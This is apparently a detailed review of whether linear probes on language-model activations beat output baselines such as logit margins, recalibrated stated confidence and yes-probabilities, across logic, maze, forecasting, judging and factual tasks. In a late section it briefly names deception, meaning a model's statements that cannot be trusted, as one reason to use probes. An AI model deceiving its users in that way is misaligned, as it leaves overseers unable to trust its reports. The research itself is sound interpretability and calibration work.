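The questions come from 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written in 20 versions about different subjects. The model read the premises and a conclusion, then had to say in one word whether the conclusion followed. Each of the 600 versions had a valid conclusion and a corrupted one that differed by a single change of meaning. Of these changes, 527 reversed a claim, 46 replaced one person or thing with another, and 27 swapped two parts of the sentence. For example, one swap changed the conclusion that the application builds and the module counts as tested to say that the module builds and the application counts as tested.

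The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer at one token. To keep it from memorising the structures, Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. They also chose the layer without using the test structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 overall and at least 0.90 on every structure.

A probe can do well here without checking the logic, because some corrupted conclusions sound odd on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, the probe's AUROC only fell from 0.962 to 0.817. For negated conclusions, it was still 0.933 without the premises. The premises mattered much more when the corruption only swapped who did what, where removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. The activations therefore reflect whether the conclusion follows, but a good part of the 0.964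 comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds.

### From the activations to the answer

The margin is a simple function of the final activations. If h is the list of activations after the last layer and u is the difference between the output layer's weights for YES and for NO, then

m = u · h,

and a forced choice between the two words depends only on the sign of m.

The answer can't carry more information about validity than the margin, because the margin determines the answer. Any rule that predicts validity from the answer therefore also works from the margin. By the same reasoning, h is at least as informative as m.

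This argument compares only the best possible predictors, so the lead of the actual layer-18 probe is an experimental result. The argument also applies only to a single forced choice. If the model writes out its reasoning first, each new token adds computation, and the final answer can be better than the original margin.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the AUROC was 0.5 for the answers, 0.887 for the margin and 0.964 for the probe. The probe's lead over the margin was 0.076 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096). Most of the information the probe found had therefore reached the logits. Some of it also showed in the answers when Villuri and colleagues negated the question, which reverses every correct answer. The model then answered NO 40 times, 32 of them for corrupted conclusions, where the right answer was now YES, and its accuracy fell to 38%.

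Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What can repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A different threshold |
| Misalignment | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Low | About as low | Neither |

Misalignment here means that the output layer reads the activations along the wrong direction, and has nothing to do with the model's goals. Qwen3-0.6B had some misalignment, but its threshold was the larger problem. The distance between valid and corrupted conclusions, measured as d′, was 1.72 along the output direction and 2.28 along the probe's, so the output direction was somewhat worse but still useful.

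### What one threshold repairs

All 1,200 margins were positive, and their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of 2.93, which barely changed with the choice of test structure.

| | Accuracy | Errors in 1,200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 50.0% | 600 |
| Margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 228 |
| Probe | 89.8% | 122 |

The threshold, like the probe, was fitted on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth, so this comparison meets the definition of surviving gain. The raw gain is 39.8 points and the surviving gain is 8.8, or 22% of it. The new threshold, a single number, accounts for the other 31 points. But the probe still makes 46% fewer errors than the margin with its new threshold, which could matter a great deal to anyone relying on the verdicts.

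The remaining 8.8 points seem to come entirely from better ranking. If the scores in each class are normal with equal variance, the maximum accuracy is 80.4% at an AUROC of 0.887 and 89.8% at 0.964. Both methods are at about these limits, so a better threshold wouldn't help either much.

Villuri and colleagues got 81.0% again without using labels by setting the threshold at the median margin, which assumes only that half of the conclusions are valid. Platt scaling did no better. Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from a meaningless input, reached only 55.9%. Its estimates varied by two standard deviations depending on which meaningless text replaced the question, so the bias seems to depend on the input containing real premises.

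In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found something similar with a larger model. They averaged each answer's log-probability over 100 questions, chosen so that every answer was correct equally often, and subtracted that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. On yes-or-no reading questions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%, while contextual calibration raised it to 70.8%. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1 points, so it had little bias to remove. On arithmetic questions, contextual calibration improved the untuned model almost as much as subtracting the averages did, but on four-option exam questions it lowered that model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points.

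Qwen3-0.6B also caught up with the probe when Villuri and colleagues let it write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 90.2%, slightly above the probe's 89.8%. The gain came from extra computation rather than recalibration, because the reasoning produces new information about each question. Still, a developer who has the computing power for the extra tokens doesn't need the probe to get accurate verdicts from this model.

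### Prompts move the threshold more than the ranking

Four solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50.0% to 81.9%, almost as high as with the fitted threshold. Villuri and colleagues compared the margins on the same questions with and without the examples. The AUROC hardly changed (0.880 without them, 0.893 with them), but the mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. They conclude that the examples mainly recentred the scores.

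The examples also changed the order of many questions. If they had only shifted every margin by the same amount, the rank correlation between the old and new margins would have been 1, but it was 0.79. The new order was only slightly better on average.

To test whether offsets explain the effect of prompts more generally, Villuri and colleagues ran five models with three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options, for 120 configurations in total. In the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the size of the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance no matter how good the ranking was.

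Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a model whose margins all lie on one side of zero must score 50% on balanced questions. The ranking stayed fairly stable, which is more informative. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the AUROC of the margin. Fitting a threshold to each prompt also removed most of the differences in accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, their standard deviation fell from 10.7 points to 2.2.

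A threshold fitted to one prompt may not work for another. On Qwen3-0.6B, a transferred threshold gave accuracies of 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Bhatt and Ivanova found even less transfer. Only 10% of their transfers between prompt formats kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias, which was their criterion for success. An output baseline therefore needs a new threshold for every prompt, which makes it less convenient than "one parameter" suggests.

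### The lead shrinks in larger models

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of the margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

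In the two larger models, the margin ranks the conclusions almost as well as the probe does. The probe's remaining leads are close to the limit of what the experiment can detect, with confidence intervals of 0.001 to 0.019 for the 4B model and just above zero to 0.019 for the 8B model. But a lead of 0.010 isn't trivial when the margin already scores near 1, because the probe puts about 1.1% of valid and corrupted pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% for the margin.

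For the 4B model, Villuri and colleagues also report a probe accuracy of 95.0%, which is 1.8 points better than the model's free-form answers and 2.3 points better than the margin with a fitted threshold. The model had no threshold problem to correct, and fitting a threshold did not reduce the probe's small gain. The probe was right on about 52 (63.4%) of the 82 questions that the model got wrong. It made about 60 errors in total, so roughly 30 must have been on questions that the model got right.

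The 8B model's free-form answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO. Of the rest, 93.7% were right. Villuri and colleagues describe the rise in accuracy from 84.8% to 94.2% as a success for calibration, but forcing the model to choose already gave 94.3% without a fitted threshold, so the gain came from reading the logits instead of the text. Comparing a probe with this model's written answers would have given the probe an advantage of about nine points unrelated to knowledge or calibration.

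The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before instruction tuning, so the offset didn't come from training the model to please people. The untuned 4B model had an offset close to zero and scored 91.4%.

### Mazes and arbitrary labels

A second task removed plausibility as a clue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so a probe given only the position performed at chance (AUROC 0.500). Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

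On paths of four to six steps, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. Villuri and colleagues diagnose this as absence, meaning that the model hadn't worked out the endpoint, so there was little for either method to find. Their method can therefore return this diagnosis, which is useful to know because a flexible enough probe might have found a spurious signal.

The study's best evidence for reading the activations comes from paths of two or three steps. The probe had an AUROC of 0.704 and the margin 0.587, a lead of 0.118. Under the same normal assumption as before, the best threshold would give accuracies of about 65% for the probe and 56% for the margin. The probe's raw gain over the model's answers would be about 15 points, and about 9 of those would remain when it is compared with the margin. That is more than half, compared with 22% for the logic questions. The probe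 seems to add the most when the model has only partly solved a problem and little of its result has reached the output.

The results for the larger Qwen3-1.7B were closer to the pattern in the logic questions. The model answered 52.5% of the maze questions correctly, but its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

Threshold correction failed completely in some of the 30 configurations with arbitrary labels. When Villuri and colleagues asked the 4B model to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they didn't, one order of the options gave an AUROC of 0.03. The model had ranked nearly all corrupted conclusions above the valid ones. No threshold can fix a reversed ranking, and accuracy stayed near 50% after the correction. This case doesn't fit any of the three diagnoses, because the margin is informative but in the reverse of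 the usual direction. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.97, and a few labelled examples would be enough to show that it needs reversing. The arbitrary-label results therefore show that the threshold isn't always the only problem, but they don't show that the activations are needed.

### When the model writes its own conclusion

Most claims about hidden knowledge come from experiments in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues tried this too, asking the models to write the conclusions themselves. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

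The text features did as well as the probes or better. When keyword overlap determined correctness, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 on new structures and the probe 0.856. When two language models judged the answers instead, the classifier's lead on the 4B model grew to about 13 points (0.947 against 0.818 under strict judging). Adding the activations to the text features didn't help. The text features did well because these models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which made the errors easy to see in the text.

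The keyword labels had also been too lenient, marking 15.7% of the answers as correct when the strict judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's wording, so a probe that detects the wording will appear to detect correctness, even on structures it has never seen.

These results show that output baselines based only on probabilities can be too weak, because the answer itself may reveal its quality. A probe that reads the activations after the answer has access to that information, so it should have to beat a baseline that uses it too. The results don't rule out that the activations contain information beyond the text.

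### One-sided answers in other models

The logic and maze questions are synthetic and in English, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. The questions also have only two possible answers, unlike the factual questions on which other researchers reported a relative gap of 40% between internal and external knowledge.

Many models favour one answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They scored each model by its accuracy on the questions whose answer is yes or on those whose answer is no, whichever was lower, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 did better than chance. The score uses only the models' answers, so we don't know how many of the other 20 ranked the questions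 well but had a bad threshold for answering yes.

Small models can also favor "false" or "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters whether statements were true, false or neither. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and the "neither" statements were about invented things. Models tended to overuse one label, often "false". Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, called 94% of the false medical statements false, but also 56% of the true ones and 92% of those about invented medicines. Mistral-7B-Instruct favored "neither", which it used for 85% of the false medical statements.

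Qwen labelled 41% of the true medical statements and 4% of the false ones as true, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about 1. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of statement was about 67%. As a rough estimate, moving the threshold would raise this to about 78% if its scores are normal with equal variance. On the medical statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report a correlation between predicted and correct labels of 0.77 for their probe and 0.33 for the prompt. Since they took whichever label had the highest probability, some of that difference probably comes from the thresholds.

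Larger and newer models have response biases too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas while varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference for either word but had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever label stood for it. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so we can't calculate how much accuracy is lost to these biases. They do make it unsafe to assume that response bias disappears with scale, even though the Qwen3 results might suggest that it does.

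### How much a threshold explains elsewhere

The main rival to the threshold explanation comes from a study of multiple-choice questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56.7% of questions correctly, while the first probe got 76.3% right. The two probes used very different directions, which Park and colleagues take as evidence of misalignment between the model's knowledge and its predictions. They then edited the activations to align the model's choice with the first probe, and the model's accuracy rose to 73.5%.

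The main comparisons don't correct the logits of the options, so the gap could still be partly miscalibration. The results on BBQ, a test of social bias, suggest that it is. About half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer them, so the right answer is "undetermined". Llama chose that answer in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Adding a constant to that answer's score might correct a general tendency to avoid it. On most tests of factual knowledge, such as the science and social science parts of MMLU, the probe had almost no lead over Llama.

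*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) includes the missing baseline, and its results are much more favourable to internal access. Peng and Nuchged asked five models that accept audio to classify the emotion in recordings from two speech collections as happy, sad, angry or neutral. For each model and collection, they measured the accuracy of the model's answers, a fitted rule that used only the logits of the four options, and a probe on the activations at the same token. The rule could reweight the logits as well as shift them, so it was a stronger baseline than a threshold.

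| | Answers | Fitted rule on logits | Probe | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D recordings | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% | 23% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D recordings | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% | 83% |
| Mean of all ten combinations | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% | 65% |

Both parts of the gain were positive in all ten combinations, and the part that no rule on the logits recovered was the larger one in six. Qwen2-Audio's result resembles that of Qwen3-0.6B on the logic questions, where a little over a fifth of the gain remained once calibration was controlled. For Phi-4-MM, most of the information about emotion did not reach the four logits.

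Even when a large gain survives, the model may not be using the information behind it. Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. They replaced the part of one recording's activations that carried the extra information with the same part from the other recording. This changed the model's answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the same size, so the answers hardly depended on the signal about emotion that the probe had found.

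## Probes against stated confidence in forecasting and judging models

Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model writes next to its answers. The two ranked the forecasts almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. But the probe's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. The probe was therefore better only in calibration, and the researchers did not recalibrate the stated probabilities.

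### The forecaster and its probe

The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is Qwen3-8B with further reinforcement learning on forecasting. It answers questions such as which stadium will host the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge. Most prompts also contain five news articles, and the prompt states that the Brier score will determine the model's reward. The model reasons, then gives a short answer and the probability that it is right. Sarfati and colleagues sampled ten forecasts for each of 302 test questions and used another language model to mark them.

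The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. Someone who acted on every forecast above 0.5 would therefore include some groups that are wrong more often than right. A single increasing curve could correct this by lowering 0.75 to 0.44 and 0.93 to 0.70.

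The probe is more elaborate than one that averages the activations. If X is the table of layer-21 activations, with one row for each of the N tokens in the prompt and the reasoning, the probe computes

C = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR),

where L and R each reduce a token's activations to 64 numbers. Each entry of C measures how strongly two learned features occur together across the text. A weighted sum of the 4,096 entries, passed through a logistic curve, gives the probability that the forecast is right. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so training sets a little over half a million weights.

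Sarfati and colleagues report raw probabilities for both methods, but this favours the probe, because training it to minimise log loss had already fitted its scale to labelled forecasts. They also tried three probe designs at 36 layers and seven positions in the text, and seem to have chosen the best one using the same 302 questions on which they measured its ECE. That could make the ECE look slightly better than it is.

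The paper concludes that the model's overconfidence is more a failure of self-report than of self-knowledge. The AUROCs support a narrower claim, that the model mainly gets the scale of its stated probabilities wrong, because those probabilities already separate right forecasts from wrong ones as well as the probe does.

On questions from other news sources, the probe still had a lower ECE than stated confidence, but by a smaller margin (0.064 against 0.089 for sports news, and 0.140 against 0.178 for Al Jazeera). Stated confidence ranked the Al Jazeera forecasts only a little better than chance (AUROC 0.587), which a new calibration curve couldn't fix.

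The same team also proposes the probe as a lie detector for written reasoning. Removing a single news article changed the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those, the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated samples, but the probe's estimate still moved, and 78.5% of the time it moved in the same direction as the stated probability. This makes the probe a better guide than the reasoning text to whether the article affected the forecast. But the team selected these cases because the stated probability, which is also an output, had changed, so comparing the stated probabilities with and without the article would have revealed the effect without a probe.

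### Where the probe also ranks better

The results for other models in the study are more favourable to internal access:

| Model and task | Probe AUROC | Best output AUROC | Probe ECE | Output ECE | Output recalibrated for ECE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasting | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 | No |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 | No |
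| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B with confidence training, mathematics | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 | Yes |

The two GLM models are general-purpose models that the team did not train for forecasting. Their reasoning often contains a draft of the answer or of the probability, which the probe could pick up. For GLM-4.7-Flash, Sarfati and colleagues removed the forecasts with drafted answers, which left 423 of 2,960. The probe's lead in AUROC fell from 0.099 to 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111) and was no longer significant. For GLM-4.5-Air, they removed the forecasts with drafted probabilities, which left 1,747 and a lead of 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149). This control is looser because drafted answers could remain, but recalibration can't explain a lead in ranking that large.

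All three forecasting probes have an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.79, but stated confidence ranks forecasts much better in the model with forecasting training. That training may have taught the model to state most of what a probe could find, as T0's training on its test tasks may have done in the early experiments. This explanation is tentative because the models also differ in other ways.

For mathematics, the team trained probes on 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 145 harder competition problems, with four attempts at each. The probe read the activations just before the final answer. With the ordinary Qwen3-8B, it had an ECE of 0.083, while the model's token probabilities had one of 0.270 even after isotonic regression. This is a calibration gain that survives recalibration. The likely reason is that a curve fitted to easier problems promises too much on harder ones.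 (This model didn't state a confidence, so the baseline was narrower than in the forecasting test.)

The team also trained a copy of Qwen3-8B with a method that optimises its answers and its stated confidence separately. The probe still ranked this model's answers better than token probabilities did (0.929 against 0.865). But after isotonic regression, the stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The paper gives the difference as 0.040, although these figures differ by 0.018. Its confidence interval, 0.009 to 0.074, also favours the stated confidence.

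### Probes for models that judge answers

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better, and they need to know when to trust its verdict. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict whether a verdict is right. The probe reads a middle layer at the last token, and they trained it to minimise the Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts. The judges reasoned about each pair of responses, chose one and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers did not recalibrate this confidence.

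Averaged over six Llama and Qwen judges, the ECEs were:

| Test set | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (same source as the training data) | 0.134 | 0.042 |
| PPE Preference (same source as the training data) | 0.164 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench (new) | 0.162 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench (new and easier) | 0.040 | 0.129 |

On JudgeBench, the probe halves the calibration error but ranks the verdicts only slightly better than stated confidence. Across the same six judges and gpt-oss-20b, the mean AUROC is 0.616 for the probe and 0.604 for stated confidence. For gpt-oss-20b alone, stated confidence ranks better (0.645 against 0.620). JudgeBench has only 620 pairs, so leads of one or two points could easily be chance. As with Eternis-Forecaster, the probe's advantage here is mostly better calibration.

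The result reverses on RewardBench because the six judges are much more accurate there. They were right on about 88% of its pairs, compared with 64% of the PPE Preference pairs, so their high stated confidence was mostly justified and the probe's estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues call the probe conservative and argue that this is desirable in medicine or law, where false positives are harmful. Caution does make sense in those settings, but this is a weak argument for the probe, because anyone who wants to accept fewer verdicts can raise the threshold on stated confidence.

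### What happens when the baseline gets a curve too

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) calibrated the output baselines with isotonic regression, fitted on the same questions used to train the probe. The forecasting and judging comparisons lacked this correction. They tested three models on seven datasets of factual, mathematical and exam questions.

They asked how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, before it has written any particular answer. To measure this, they sampled 100 answers to each question and took the share that were right, μ. A forecast s then gets a penalty of (s − μ)². They call agreement with μ capability calibration, and agreement with the correctness of a single answer response calibration. The expected Brier scores differ by the randomness of the answers:

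single-answer score = capability score + average of μ(1 − μ).

For example, if a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has a capability score of 0 but an expected single-answer score of 0.21. This extra amount is the same for every method that sees only the question, so both measures give the same expected gap between a probe and an output baseline.

One baseline was a stated probability, which the model gave after reasoning about its uncertainty. The other was the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the model could answer the question. The probe was linear and read the activations at the last token of the question, averaged over layers. These are the mean Brier scores over the seven datasets, with the share of the probe's gain over stated confidence that survives recalibration:

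| | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.184 | 0.238 | 0.085 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.053 |
| Probability of "Yes", raw | 0.150 | 0.294 | 0.194 |
| Probability of "Yes", recalibrated | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.072 |
| Probe | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.073 |
| Surviving share | 22% | 13% | Negative |

The probe beats raw stated confidence on average for all three models, but recalibration removes most or all of its lead. For Olmo, the probe still beats both recalibrated baselines on all seven datasets. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated stated confidence ties with the probe on one dataset and beats it on the other six.

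Qwen3-8B answers 3% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA correctly but states much higher probabilities, for a Brier score of 0.467. The probe reduces this by 0.436, to 0.031, and isotonic regression reduces it to 0.027. Both methods improve the score only by correcting for the model's low overall accuracy. Their predictions don't identify which questions it will get right (the rank correlations with μ are 0.03 and 0.04).

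The result is the opposite on the MATH dataset, where Qwen3-8B's probe scores 0.047 and the better of the two recalibrated baselines scores 0.074. The rank correlations are 0.71 for the probe and 0.40 for the baseline, so the probe captures information about problem difficulty that the output doesn't convey.

On gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence has a higher mean rank correlation (0.49) than the probe (0.36). The probe is at a disadvantage here because it is applied to the question before the model has generated anything, while the model states its confidence after some reasoning. Yang and colleagues recommend probes mainly because they take less compute than generating a single token.

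On TriviaQA, isotonic regression reduced the ECE of stated confidence in the three models from 0.17–0.32 to 0.02–0.04. If it worked about as well on Eternis-Forecaster's forecasts, the ECE of its stated confidence would match the probe's 0.044. This would have been easy to check with the thousands of labelled forecasts used to train the probe.

### Probes can be badly calibrated too

A probe's calibration depends on its training data and loss function. When Radharapu and colleagues trained their probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge with cross-entropy instead of the Brier score, its ECE on PPE Correctness rose from 0.037 to 0.150, which is worse than the 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence. On RewardBench, the same change lowered the ECE from 0.120 to 0.065. They describe cutting off the probe's raw output at 0 and 1, which suits the Brier loss better than cross-entropy and may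 partly explain the worse result on PPE Correctness. Sarfati and colleagues got good calibration with cross-entropy, but only from some probe designs. Their attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident.

The worst-calibrated probes come from a medical study. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models to tell correct answers to exam questions from wrong ones. They trained the probes on 800 examples in textbook style and tested them on that style and on rewrites as patient questions, clinical notes and casual messages. The mean ECE was 0.341, and it was 0.231 even in the textbook style used for training. A probe with a few thousand weights can fit 800 examples almost perfectly, which tends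 to push its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

Platt scaling lowered the mean ECE to 0.135, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues suspect that isotonic regression overfitted the small calibration set. They point out that 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style stayed above 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. But with about 100 test examples per combination, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would show an ECE of nearly 0.1 by chance, so much of the remaining error may be noise.

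The probe's best threshold was as unstable as the thresholds for the models' own answers in earlier experiments. For Llama-3-8B, the most accurate threshold was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual messages. Using 0.5 for every style lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. That loss is small given how widely the best threshold varied, probably because few of the probabilities lay between the extremes.

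Whether this probe seems useful depends on the output baseline, even before controlling for calibration. Its AUROC was 6 to 11 points higher than that of a baseline measuring agreement between repeated answers. But for Llama-3-8B, the model's own probability of "Yes", when asked whether the answer was correct, had the same mean AUROC as the probe, 0.770. For Qwen2.5-7B the difference was less than a point, and for the two smaller Gemma models the probe scored 4 to 5 points higher. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style on the test data, so the probe's leads are more likely to be overstated than understated.

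A probe can also become overconfident if it is trained on questions that are too easy. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained probes on questions that their models answered with over 90% accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right only 24.7% of the time, and a probe that read its activations after the answer had an ECE of 0.551. The researchers then retrained the probe while randomly switching off parts of the model's attention layers, so that the model made mistakes on the easy questions. The new probe had an ECE of 0.179 when applied to the intact model.

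However, its ranking got worse, with the AUROC falling from 0.685 to 0.624. Across 12 combinations of model, test set and probe position, this treatment improved the Brier score in 11 and lowered the AUROC in 6. Hager and colleagues compare it to recalibration after training. On GPQA, the improved Llama probe had a Brier score of 0.227, still worse than the 0.186 from always forecasting 24.7%. But that constant forecast requires knowing the accuracy on hard questions, which Hager and colleagues assumed a developer wouldn't know.

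### What a calibration gain is worth

Someone who would normally ask the model still has four reasons to consider a probe. It takes little compute to run, it may help when the model's statements can't be trusted (as with deception), its training labels can define a task that is hard to describe in a prompt, and it may express the model's confidence on a better-calibrated scale. The last benefit doesn't require the probe to add information to the model's stated confidence, so it can exist even when AUROC is unchanged. For example, if a company acts on forecasts that are at least 60% likely to be right, it loses money by acting on forecasts that the model states with 0.75 confidence but that are right 44% of the time. A probe that gives those forecasts 0.44 prevents the loss.

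Fitting a curve to the stated confidence could prevent the same loss more simply. Both methods need labelled cases, but Platt scaling has two parameters, while Eternis-Forecaster's probe has half a million. Platt scaling also works on commercial models whose activations are inaccessible. The difference in parameters matters most when labels are scarce. Yang and colleagues had only 348 training questions from GPQA, and on that dataset both recalibrated baselines beat the probe on two of the three models.

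The case for recalibrating outputs instead of using a probe is weaker when the questions change. A recalibration curve assumes that a confidence of 0.9 will keep corresponding to the same accuracy, and the competition problems show that this assumption can fail badly for token probabilities. Probes sometimes transfer better. Yang and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B, trained on MATH, had a Brier score of 0.077 on competition problems from AIME, better than both output baselines even after those were recalibrated on AIME itself (0.090 and 0.133). But the same probe scored 0.857 on SimpleQA, far worse than the model's raw stated confidence. Yang and colleagues didn't test curves fitted on one dataset and applied to another, so we don't know which method is safer when the questions change.

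Saving compute is a better argument for probes than calibration, though a model's outputs can also take little compute. Getting the probability of "Yes" requires generating only one token. Sarfati and colleagues also had the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer without reasoning, which took 50 to 70 times less compute. Its average stated confidence on each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its stated confidence after reasoning. An early estimate of confidence therefore doesn't always require access to the activations, and the same labelled forecasts could calibrate it.

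## Hidden factual knowledge measured by ranking answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured factual knowledge by how a score ranks several answers to the same question. On average, a probe did 40% better on this measure than the best score they took from the models' outputs, and they call the difference hidden knowledge. Because the measure depends only on the order of the answers, a badly placed threshold can't explain the gap, and recalibration leaves it intact. However, only the probe learned from labelled examples.

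### Knowledge as a share of correctly ordered pairs

Suppose a question has a set C of correct answers, including different wordings of the same name, and a set W of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function S gives each answer a number. Gekhman and colleagues define the model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

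K = (1 / |C||W|) Σ 1[S(c) > S(w)],

where the sum runs over every c in C and every w in W. If K is 1, every correct answer scores above every wrong one, which they treat as full knowledge. K is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures instead of half successes. (The full definition also averages over paraphrases of the question, but the experiment used one wording.)

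A scoring function is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use the activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external one. Nobody can test every external function, so they chose three:

- the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities
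- the same probability normalised for length, by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens
- the yes-probability, or the model's probability that a proposed answer is correct (here the options were "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect)

The internal function was a linear probe on the activations after the model had processed both the question and the answer.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

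| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | Normalised for length | Yes-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
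| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so it would reject every answer at the usual threshold. Comparing by accuracy could therefore have made this probe look much worse than it does here.

### Three models and four kinds of fact

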